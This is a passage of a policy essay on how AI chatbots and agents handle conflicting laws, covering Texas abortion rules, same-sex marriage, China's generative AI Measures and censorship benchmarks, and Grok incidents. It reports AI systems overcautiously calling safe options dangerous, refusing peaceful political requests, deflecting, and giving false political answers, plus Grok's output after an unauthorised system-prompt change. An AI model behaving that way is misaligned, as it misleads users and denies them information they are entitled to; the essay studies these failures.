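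New York, by contrast, has tried to restrict speech by opponents of abortion. In 2024 its attorney general, Letitia James, sued anti-abortion groups for promoting "abortion pill reversal", which involves taking the hormone progesterone after the first abortion pill to try to continue the pregnancy. Gryboski (2026), in *Judge expands order barring New York AG from censoring pro-life groups*, reports that a federal judge has extended an order protecting such speech to more groups. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists considers the treatment unproven. A chatbot should report that judgement to women in both New York and Texas because of the evidence, regardless of what either state's attorney general would prefer.

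### Whether Bigelow covers a chatbot

No court has clearly decided whether a chatbot's answer gets the same protection as Bigelow's newspaper. Readers have a constitutional interest in receiving information, which suggests the answer should be protected even though a machine wrote it. But in May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech.

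It is also unclear whether Section 230 covers chatbots. This federal law protects online services from most liability for what other people post. A search engine that links to a clinic has a strong claim to that protection, but a chatbot writes its own sentences, so a plaintiff can argue that they are the company's content. The law's two main sponsors in Congress have taken that view.

In 1996 Congress extended the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century federal obscenity law, to computer services, and the Act's wording covers information about how to get an abortion. The Clinton administration considered that part unconstitutional and said it would not enforce it. A later administration could decide to enforce it, but would face the same First Amendment problem.

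### The request from Texas, step by step

An AI responding to the woman's question can go through five steps, from stating the law to placing an order. Different people bear the legal risk at each step.

The AI should begin with the law. Texas bans abortion except when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life or a major bodily function. Someone who performs an illegal abortion can go to prison for life, but the ban doesn't punish the woman. Despite this exemption, police in Starr County arrested Lizelle Herrera for murder in 2022 over a self-induced abortion, and she spent time in jail before the district attorney dropped the charge. If a friend wants to order abortion pills for a woman, the AI should mention House Bill 7.

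The AI should then give her the medical facts. The usual method of abortion with pills combines mifepristone, which blocks a hormone that pregnancy needs, with misoprostol, which makes the womb contract. US regulators approve it up to ten weeks of pregnancy. The AI should explain that the pills don't treat an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can be fatal. It should also tell her that very heavy bleeding, severe pain or a lasting fever needs urgent care, which Texas doctors may lawfully give. Sharing this information doesn't supply a drug, and withholding it could lead to a death.

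Some of these facts change quickly. A federal appeals court banned the mailing of mifepristone in May 2026, and the Supreme Court soon temporarily blocked that ruling. NPR's *Despite state bans, abortions have almost doubled* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts project that sends pills to about 3,500 patients a month responded to the ban by offering patients a refund, a wait, or misoprostol alone, which can be more painful and was less effective in some studies. Most patients chose not to wait. A model that relied on its training data that weekend would have given them outdated information.

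If the woman then asks where she can go, the AI can name clinics in New Mexico, which is close to what Bigelow did. Texas can't punish her for travelling, but some Texas counties and towns let private citizens sue people who drive a woman along their roads for an abortion elsewhere, so the AI should warn a friend who is giving her a lift. The AI can also tell her that telehealth services in shield-law states post pills to Texas, and that this is illegal under Texas law. It should distinguish this from visiting a clinic, because the people helping her are in a different legal position.

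Finally, she may ask an AI agent to act for her. The agent can book an appointment in Albuquerque, since the abortion will be legal where it happens. Placing an order for delivery in Texas is different, because the agent would be helping with a delivery that Texas forbids.

| Step | Risk for the woman | Risk for the company offering the AI | Risk for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the law | Very low; a wrong answer could mislead her | Very low | None |
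| Giving medical facts | Low; the chat could become evidence against someone else | Low | None |
| Naming clinics in other states | Low; she may lawfully travel | Low under Bigelow, though untested for AI | Low for care given in its own state |
| Describing pills by post | Low, but a friend who supplies them could face a suit | Uncertain | High in Texas for any pills it sends |
| Placing an order for delivery in Texas | She is exempt, but leaves a record | Highest: a plaintiff could accuse it of helping to provide the pills | High in Texas; much lower at home if a shield law applies |

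Texas exempts the patient but not everyone who acts for her, which weakens the best argument for letting an agent place the order, namely that the woman breaks no law by placing it herself. A friend who obtains the pills and hands them over isn't exempt, and an agent run by a company looks more like the friend than like the woman acting for herself. A court might disagree, and nobody has tested the point.

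By default, the AI should decline to place the order, explain why, and give her accurate information about the drugs and the services. This respects the elected legislature's decision without keeping her ignorant. Most women would need only a few minutes to fill in the form themselves. Declining is a greater burden on someone who can't easily use a website or whose partner watches her phone, and a developer should admit that.

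A company could better protect a woman who asks its AI about abortion by keeping less of the conversation. In 2022, Nebraska police obtained a mother's and daughter's Facebook messages about abortion pills and used them in a prosecution. California now restricts its technology companies from handing over communications to other states for abortion investigations. *New York Shield Law guidance explains protections and health-record rules* (2026) describes steps that businesses in New York must take before they release covered records. These rules help only with data that a company has kept, and a chat may also remain on the woman's phone.

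### What chatbots have told users

An AI can withhold information without refusing to answer, by making a safe option sound dangerous. In *Automating untruths* (2024), McMahon and McMahon asked ChatGPT 65 questions about self-managed medication abortion and analysed about 11,000 words of answers. ChatGPT correctly described abortion pills as safe and effective under a clinician's supervision. But it repeatedly called self-managed abortion dangerous, which the researchers found contradicted a large body of evidence.

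A woman in Texas who believed those answers might have delayed until the pills were less suitable, or chosen a worse method. The error may have come from caution rather than a view about abortion, but the effect on her would have been much the same either way.

The study tested a chatbot that is now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also didn't compare states, so it can't show whether a Texan gets a different answer from a New Yorker. A developer could find out by sending identical questions from accounts in Houston and Albany, repeating them many times because answers vary. The answers should describe each state's law differently but give the same information about the drugs. If the drug information differed, that would suggest that a state's ban was affecting the model's medical advice.

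### Why marriage is easier

Texas voters approved a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage in 2005, with about three-quarters in favour. The marriage ban has a stronger direct mandate than the state's abortion ban, but an AI shouldn't apply it. In Obergefell v. Hodges (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that every state must let same-sex couples marry and recognise their marriages from elsewhere. The ban is still in the Texas constitution, but officials can't enforce it.

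After Dobbs, many people worried that the Court would overrule Obergefell too. Justice Clarence Thomas had written that it should reconsider the decision. Congress responded with the Respect for Marriage Act (2022), which requires the federal government and every state to recognise a marriage that was valid where the couple married, whatever their sex or race. It doesn't require states to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. If the Court ever overruled Obergefell, Texas could refuse two men a licence, but it would still have to recognise their marriage if they married in New Mexico. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear a request to overrule Obergefell from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences.

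Obergefell and the Respect for Marriage Act have different democratic standing. In Obergefell, judges imposed same-sex marriage on states whose voters had rejected it, which is what Waldron objects to. Congress, where both Texans and New Yorkers have representatives, passed the Respect for Marriage Act. The abortion dispute lacks a comparable decision by a legislature that answers to both sides.

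Congress could also legislate on abortion judgments, because the Full Faith and Credit Clause, on which Texas relied against New York, lets it prescribe what effect one state's judgments have in another. A statute could require New York to collect Carpenter's penalty or require Texas to stop seeking collection there. Congress has passed neither, so the courts and an AI's developer have no such statute to follow.

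Some disagreement about same-sex weddings remains. In October 2025 the Texas Supreme Court changed the state's code of judicial conduct to let judges decline to perform weddings that conflict with their religious beliefs. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A company with similar beliefs might use that ruling to defend an AI that writes only for mixed-sex weddings, but it is unclear whether a mass-market app would count as the company's own expression.

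An AI can help two men in Houston marry, including with every step that was difficult in the case of the woman asking about pills. It can state the law, explain how to get a licence, suggest venues and book one. It should mention that a judge may decline to perform the ceremony, and help them find another.

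## China's rule that generative AI uphold core socialist values

When Texas and New York disagree, a developer at least has two elected legislatures to consider. No legislature voted on China's rules for generative AI, which require chatbots to uphold core socialist values and apply when a user in Shanghai asks about June 1989. The rules are public, and researchers have measured how Chinese models behave, so it is possible to check what deferring to the rules would involve.

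### What the Interim Measures require

The main text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Seven central government departments issued the Measures, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The departments relied on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, but the national legislature did not vote on the Measures.

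Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover a laboratory or company that develops a model without offering it to that public.

Article 4 requires AI services and their users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve, including prosperity, patriotism, honesty, freedom and democracy, which the government claims to practise in its own form. The article prohibits content such as material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. It doesn't explain how a chatbot should express any of the twelve values. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make answers more accurate.

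Article 14 makes companies responsible for part of the enforcement. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report this too.

Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. This covers nearly any public chatbot. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. When a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which usually means blocking it.

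The authorities enforce the rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a CAC campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material.

Later rules have mostly added detail. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require training data in line with core socialist values. The legislature's standing committee did pass one relevant text, a Cybersecurity Law amendment in force since January 2026, but its article on AI mainly provides for research support and better monitoring of risks.

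### From the values clause to a pass mark

A company must decide what a phrase like "harming the nation's image" covers before it can train a model on it. National standard GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) sets out how companies are supposed to do this. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, effective 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a police research institute helped draft it.

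The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values.

| Risk | Comparable bans elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system | Many states ban incitement to violent revolt; democracies let people campaign peacefully for a different system |
| Endangering national security or interests, or harming the national image | Security laws are common; protecting a country's image from criticism is typical of authoritarian states |
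| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | Mixed: Spain prosecuted Catalan leaders over a referendum, while Britain let Scotland hold one |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Very common for terrorism; "extremism" can mean much more |
| Promoting ethnic hatred | Common in Europe; the US Constitution protects much of this speech |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | Common for some material; many states allow adult pornography |
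| Spreading false and harmful information | Some states ban particular falsehoods, such as fraud |
| Other content that laws and regulations prohibit | Every state expects companies to obey its other laws |

Most developers would keep their models from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred even without a Chinese rule. But the rules against the first three risks also protect the Party's hold on power, as does a rule against false information if officials decide what is false.

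Compliance starts with the training data. A company samples each source before collecting from it, and excludes it if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and filters whatever it keeps. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The company also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. Each of the eight risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the keywords.

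To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks in every language the service supports. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks. They also ask at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer.

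A chatbot would therefore fail if it refused every question about Chinese politics, or if it answered them as a foreign newspaper might. The easiest way to pass is to answer many of these questions with the government's account, so companies have a reason to train models to repeat official positions as well as to refuse some questions. But it is unclear how strictly regulators apply the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that translated it, doubts that they can enforce its more stringent parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

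### Refusals, deflections and falsehoods

A chatbot that withholds information may refuse openly, deflect the question or give a false answer. After an open refusal, the user at least knows that something is missing.

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones for refusals and false answers, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and asked most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

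DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. The omission looks deliberate, but the description of Liu could be an ordinary error by a model trained on very little text about him. Most of the models date from 2023, and the newest from early 2025.

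Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a better-controlled design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions. If a model refused the version set in China but accepted the one set abroad, general caution about politics couldn't be the reason.

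| Refusals in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people. Organising had the larger effect on refusals. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests that only criticised it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

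When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between China and other places was much smaller, partly because the models deflected more. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers sent users to official channels or hedged until they were useless, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. The Chinese results are preliminary, and AI reviewers classified the answers.

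Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts for *InfoOps Bench*, which is mainly about foreign propaganda. As a control, they used 50 well-documented claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, and compared the results with those for 50 harmless political facts. The figures show how often a model stated the claim without weakening it.

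| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (American) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (American) | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 is Chinese too, but it wrote nearly all the critical posts. Declining to write a post is also less serious than declining to answer a question, since a model that avoids political advocacy may still explain what happened.

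The US government has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. A few months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST is hardly neutral here, since its DeepSeek announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But independent work agrees with its finding about language.

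Newer Chinese models seem to refuse political questions less and endorse official positions more. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested 25 current models for the evaluation company Vals AI and found that recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's latest, rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. Some criticised the government, though, and GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

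### How much of this the rule causes

The Measures and the standard call for political filtering, and Chinese models do filter political content. It is harder to show how much of that filtering comes from the rule. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish a causal link, and Liu and colleagues make no causal claim about regulation.

Pan and Xu found that where a model's developer is based matters more than the language of the question. Language should matter more if the only cause were gaps in Chinese training data, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese websites. The difference between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, refused far less than the later ones. This suggests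 that the rule had an effect, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

Other evidence shows that the rule can't fully explain how forthcoming Chinese models are. Z.ai, which makes GLM 5.2, is subject to the same Measures as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models also became less forthcoming while the Measures stayed the same. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 model gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30% for its successor, R1. Stricter enforcement or the company's caution could account for the decline.

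American models don't need the CAC's approval, but they also refused more requests set in China. Ozerov found that most of them gave answers more favorable to China when he asked in Chinese. Chinese state media in their training data may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) notes that the research it covered on this doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies.

The timing of a model's refusals can also mislead about their cause. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek refused about 31% of those on sensitive Chinese topics, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. But in early September 2025, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20% as Texas legislators were passing House Bill 7. Nobody has shown that the bill caused the increase, and the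 same caution applies to attributing a Chinese model's refusals to Chinese law.

The rule therefore probably causes much of the filtering, but nobody knows how much. Researchers could learn more by comparing the version of a model that a company registers in China with the version it offers abroad. This matters for deference because a company can't justify an omission by pointing to a law that doesn't require it.

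### The same models outside China

Suppose a publisher in Rotterdam runs Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen on its own servers to help Dutch pupils with history homework. The Measures don't apply, because the pupils aren't members of the public in mainland China, and no Dutch law protects China's national image. Someone who thought an AI in Shanghai should defer completely to the Chinese government would still have no reason to want the same answers in Rotterdam.

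China's content rules may also affect the answers people get in other countries. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and described the model as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Qwen has been downloaded more than three billion times, and Airbnb and Uber use it. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. Customers choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best models.

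Some restrictions don't carry over when people download a model. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench* with a filter on its own service. Restrictions trained into a model can spread to other models. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that DeepSeek R1's censorship appears in several languages and passes to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its answers.

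Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards the government, although the original lean "can still creep out". Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States also tended to reduce the lean. In some routine tasks, models inserted official wording that implies Taiwan is part of China, and an American image model did this too. These subjects may never come up with a hotel's booking assistant, but they will with a tool that summarises news or teaches history, and its users may not know which company trained the model.

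Chinese speakers abroad are the most exposed. On NIST's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, someone in Amsterdam who asks in Chinese would hear the Party's position almost four times as often as a neighbour who asks in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that this subjects the diaspora to a kind of manipulation that would once have harmed mainly people inside China.

Chinese state media see the criticism as an attack on a competitor. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) complain that American politicians and executives keep linking Chinese models to security and ideology. American companies do stand to gain from such warnings, and a Chinese model that anyone can inspect and retrain has an advantage over an American one that only its maker can examine. But neither point gives the Rotterdam publisher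 a reason to leave June 1989 out of a history lesson. The publisher should test the model in every language its pupils use, look for deflections as well as refusals, and correct or replace a model that fails.

### The case for deferring inside China

The case for deferring is much stronger inside China. All states set the terms on which companies may serve their public, and the Measures apply to a smaller area than some court orders from democracies. Article 2 limits them to mainland China, whereas Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove websites from its results worldwide. A foreign company that ignores the Measures inside China also substitutes its own judgement of what Chinese people should read for their government's, even though they didn't choose the company any more than they chose the government.

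Public order is a serious concern too. In June 2009 a false online rumour that Uyghur workers had raped two women led to a brawl that killed two Uyghurs at a toy factory in Shaoguan, in southern China. In Ürümqi, more than 3,000 kilometres away, protests over their deaths turned into riots that killed nearly 200 people. A chatbot that repeated such a rumour to millions of users could do terrible damage, and even an unelected government has good reason to prevent that.

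There is also a cultural argument for the rule. Developers in California have trained many leading models, largely on English text, and people in China may reasonably not want those models to teach their children what to think about family, religion or the nation. Outsiders can feel sure they are helping when they change another people's values, as would the Swedes in Walzer's thought experiment, who could use a chemical to turn every Algerian into a social democrat.

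### Where that case runs out

The public order argument justifies only some of what the Measures restrict. It supports stopping a rumour about rape or a call to attack a minority. It doesn't justify refusing to help with a peaceful petition, as Chinese models usually did in the study by Liu and colleagues, sometimes even when the petition supported the government. A state may fear any organisation it doesn't control, but that fear is about keeping power rather than public order. The argument also doesn't justify suppressing accurate accounts of the killings of 1989, which happened almost four decades ago.

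Chinese culture doesn't require silence about the 1989 killings, which weakens the cultural argument. People in Taiwan discuss them freely. In Hong Kong, crowds held a candlelight vigil every June for three decades, until the police banned it in 2020.

Sovereignty gives China's government power over companies, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to defer to that government. Elections don't either, because China has no competitive national elections. Walzer's argument is also weak for a government that punishes dissent.

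The values clause also does poorly on Fuller's test of whether people can know what the law forbids. Its text is public, but "harming the nation's image" could cover a complaint about a train station. Each company writes its own keywords and test questions, which users can't look up. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, the model refused, possibly because inscriptions on the nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. Officials probably didn't want that result, but a vague rule with penalties for saying too much will produce such mistakes.

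An AI can judge each provision of the Measures separately. It should follow the rule on labelling AI-generated images, because a shared label works only if everyone uses it. It should also refuse to promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, but for reasons unrelated to deference. The Measures provide an argument against lying for the government, since under Article 4 content should be accurate and reliable, and an invented life of Liu Xiaobo is neither. The parts that shield the Party from criticism don't give an AI or a company operating in China a reason to defer, though they give the AI a reason to warn users and the company a reason to fear penalties.

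### The American order on "woke AI"

Americans who object to the Measures should be able to explain how the Measures differ from their own government's attempt to influence AI output. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", as quoted by Dai and colleagues. Under the order, models' answers should be factually accurate and indicate uncertainty. Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

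The order's idea of neutrality is partisan. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of a "dogma" and names no conservative equivalent. It objects to AI that changes the race of historical figures, which Google's Gemini did in 2024, but it also lists systemic racism as an objectionable idea, though many social scientists study it as an ordinary subject.

| | China's Interim Measures | The American order |
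|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Seven departments of a government that voters can't remove | An elected president, whom Congress could overrule |
| Whom it covers | Every generative AI service for the mainland public | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What it protects | The political system and the nation's image, among other things | Accuracy, and neutrality as the president describes it |
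| What a company risks | Suspension, blocking, and in serious cases prosecution | Losing a contract and paying to replace the model |
| What the public can still use | Only services that the authorities tolerate | Any model, including those that agencies won't buy |

Scope explains much of why the Measures are more objectionable than Washington's order. If Beijing applied its values clause only to chatbots that ministries buy for their own staff, few people would object, because employers routinely decide how their tools should behave. If Washington applied its order to every chatbot in America, the order would be nearly as objectionable as the Measures, even though an elected president had issued it. Courts would probably strike such an order down under the First Amendment.

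A rule's content matters as well as its reach. China could require every public chatbot to give correct emergency numbers, and hardly anyone would call that censorship. The values clause is objectionable because it covers everyone and protects the rulers from criticism.

If a freely elected Chinese parliament had passed the Measures after an open debate, an AI would have a good reason to respect the ban on pornography, and perhaps some limits on insulting national heroes. It would still have little reason to hide the killings of 1989, because voters who can't learn what an earlier government did are less able to judge the present one. The lack of a democratic vote therefore weakens the case for following the milder rules more than it weakens the case for following the rules on political censorship.

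The difference in scope could shrink. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company might train one model to satisfy federal buyers and sell it to everyone else. The order reduces this risk because companies can comply partly by disclosing their instructions and test results instead of changing the model. If American chatbots for the public began avoiding the subject of systemic racism for fear of losing contracts, the United States would compare less favorably with China.

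### The request from Shanghai

The answer the user in Shanghai gets about June 1989 depends partly on which service she asks. A chatbot registered in China can't realistically answer her in full, because its operator could lose the service and its staff could face the police. It can still choose between saying that it is unable to discuss the subject, so that she knows to look elsewhere, and changing the subject or giving a false answer. The standard requires chatbots to refuse some questions, and an honest refusal meets that requirement better than a made-up answer. A company unwilling to run such a service can stay out of the market, as Google did when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010.

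She may instead use a foreign chatbot through a virtual private network. Its developer has no Chinese registration to lose and has made no promises to the Chinese government. The chatbot should answer her, starting with her safety.

The AI has to warn her specifically that the authorities punish people who commemorate the killings of June 1989, often for the broad offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". It can't point her to a clause that says what is allowed, because no published Chinese statute mentions June 1989. In 2016 police in Chengdu detained four men over a liquor label that punned on the date, and one of them spent three and a half years in prison. The AI should also warn her against forwarding the answer, as it would the student in Pakistan. The virtual private network may be illegal too, and a Chinese chatbot may be a worse place to ask, since Article 14 makes its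 operator keep records and report users who break the law.

If she wants to continue, the AI should tell her what happened. Students gathered in Tiananmen Square in April 1989 to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader, and their protest grew into a movement for political reform and against corruption. The government declared martial law in May. On the night of 3 June and the following morning, troops with tanks and rifles forced their way into central Beijing and fired on protesters and bystanders, killing many of them on the roads leading to the square. The government put the deaths at around 300, including soldiers. Other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand, and nobody has been able to investigate freely.

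The answer should include the government's position that it put down a riot and preserved the stability that made China's later growth possible. She can weigh that against the rest of the answer and reach her own view, and the AI doesn't have to tell her what to think of the Party today.

She will probably ask in Chinese, and even American models tend to be more favourable to the Chinese government in that language. A developer should compare the answers in both languages and correct any difference in the facts. Otherwise she could get a softened account even though the company never decided to defer to anyone.

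If she instead runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, the Measures don't appear to cover her private use, because they govern services for the public. No company keeps a record of her question either. But a model from a Chinese developer may have learned to avoid the subject, so she might still not get an answer.

As in the student's case, an AI agent should decline to post the account in a group chat, because Chinese rules make the person who runs the group responsible for what members post. It can still help her write down what she has learned and keep it somewhere safe.

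## How online services and AI developers apply local law

Companies that run search engines and video sites had to deal with censorship laws long before AI developers did. These companies tried most of the options that AI developers have now, and some of the results were discouraging.

### Google in China and YouTube in Pakistan

Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and removed results that the government had banned. At the foot of each affected page, it told users that some results were missing because of local law. The company argued that people in China were better off with a censored search engine and an honest notice than with no Google.

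In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, partly to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. From March it sent mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. China's network filters then blocked sensitive searches, and most users moved to Baidu, a Chinese competitor. Google was no longer censoring results itself, but people in China could read no more than before. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. Staff protested, and in 2019 an executive told US senators that the company had dropped the project.

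YouTube, which Google owns, has used local blocks. In September 2012 a trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, a crude American film mocking Muhammad, set off protests in many countries, some of them deadly. The White House asked YouTube to check whether the video broke the site's rules. YouTube decided that it didn't and left it up, but blocked it in India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and several other countries whose authorities complained that it was illegal. It also blocked the video for a time in Egypt and Libya out of concern for people's safety amid the violence there, though neither government had asked it to.

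Pakistan also wanted the video removed, but YouTube had no Pakistani version to remove it from. The government blocked the whole site and lifted the block only in January 2016, after Google launched a local version on which it could restrict individual videos. For more than three years, Pakistanis lost access to the site's lectures, music and news because of one video. The case is a strong practical argument for local restrictions, but it also shows that a government can obtain them by blocking a whole site until the company gives in.

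The film did disappear from YouTube worldwide for a while, but over copyright rather than blasphemy. In 2014 an American appeals court ordered Google to remove it because an actress claimed copyright in her few seconds on screen. A larger panel of the same court reversed the order the following year. American companies routinely apply US copyright law worldwide but apply other countries' speech laws only within those countries, and an AI developer could easily make the same distinction without noticing.

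### Human rights standards for companies

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should obey applicable law and respect human rights wherever they operate. If the two conflict, companies should still look for ways to honour human rights principles. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a legal risk, even where nobody would prosecute them. According to the official commentary, a company that cannot fully respect human rights in a particular place should respect them "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show what it tried.

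Principle 23 doesn't require a company to break the law, and it makes no exception for laws that voters approved. What it does require depends largely on what counts as impossible. A chatbot company registered in Shanghai may be able to offer no more than an honest refusal, but a foreign company that chose to register there has a weaker excuse than one founded in China.

The Global Network Initiative gives more practical instructions. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after American technology companies were heavily criticized for their conduct in China. Yahoo, for instance, had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Members agree to ask governments to put demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. They should interpret each demand, and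 the authority's jurisdiction, as narrowly as they can, and challenge demands that appear unlawful. When they block something, they should tell users unless the law forbids telling them. Outside assessors check how well the companies follow these rules.

Asking for a written legal basis is a good way to apply Fuller's conditions. It distinguishes a published rule from an official's phone call and leaves a record that a court or journalist can examine later. The system works badly when the order is secret. EFF, the digital-rights group, left the initiative in 2013 because American surveillance law prevented member companies from being open about what they had handed over.

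The initiative's founders also had particular items in mind, such as a web page or an email account. A company can narrowly interpret an order to remove one video, but an order that a chatbot stop insulting the president covers countless sentences not yet written.

### Orders against Grok

On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara issued an order of this kind, blocking offensive replies by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok had answered users with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Turkish law punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison. The authorities restricted access to about 50 posts but left the chatbot itself available. They treated Grok's replies like YouTube videos, blocking individual items, so Grok could still post new insults.

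Turkey's law against insulting the president is a poor candidate for deference. In 2021, in Vedat Şorli v. Turkey, the European Court of Human Rights found that it gives the president more protection than the European Convention on Human Rights allows. Even without that law, a developer would have reason to stop its chatbot swearing about someone's dead mother. Grok was also praising Hitler that week. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* links Grok's antisemitic comments to an unauthorised change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It also notes that xAI's risk framework from the following month contained no safeguard against such changes.

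In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used to disinfect the camp against typhus. Prosecutors in Paris, where denying the Holocaust is a crime, added the remark to an existing investigation of X. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because users were using it to make sexualised images of real people. X responded with several restrictions, including one that stopped users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in countries where such pictures were illegal.

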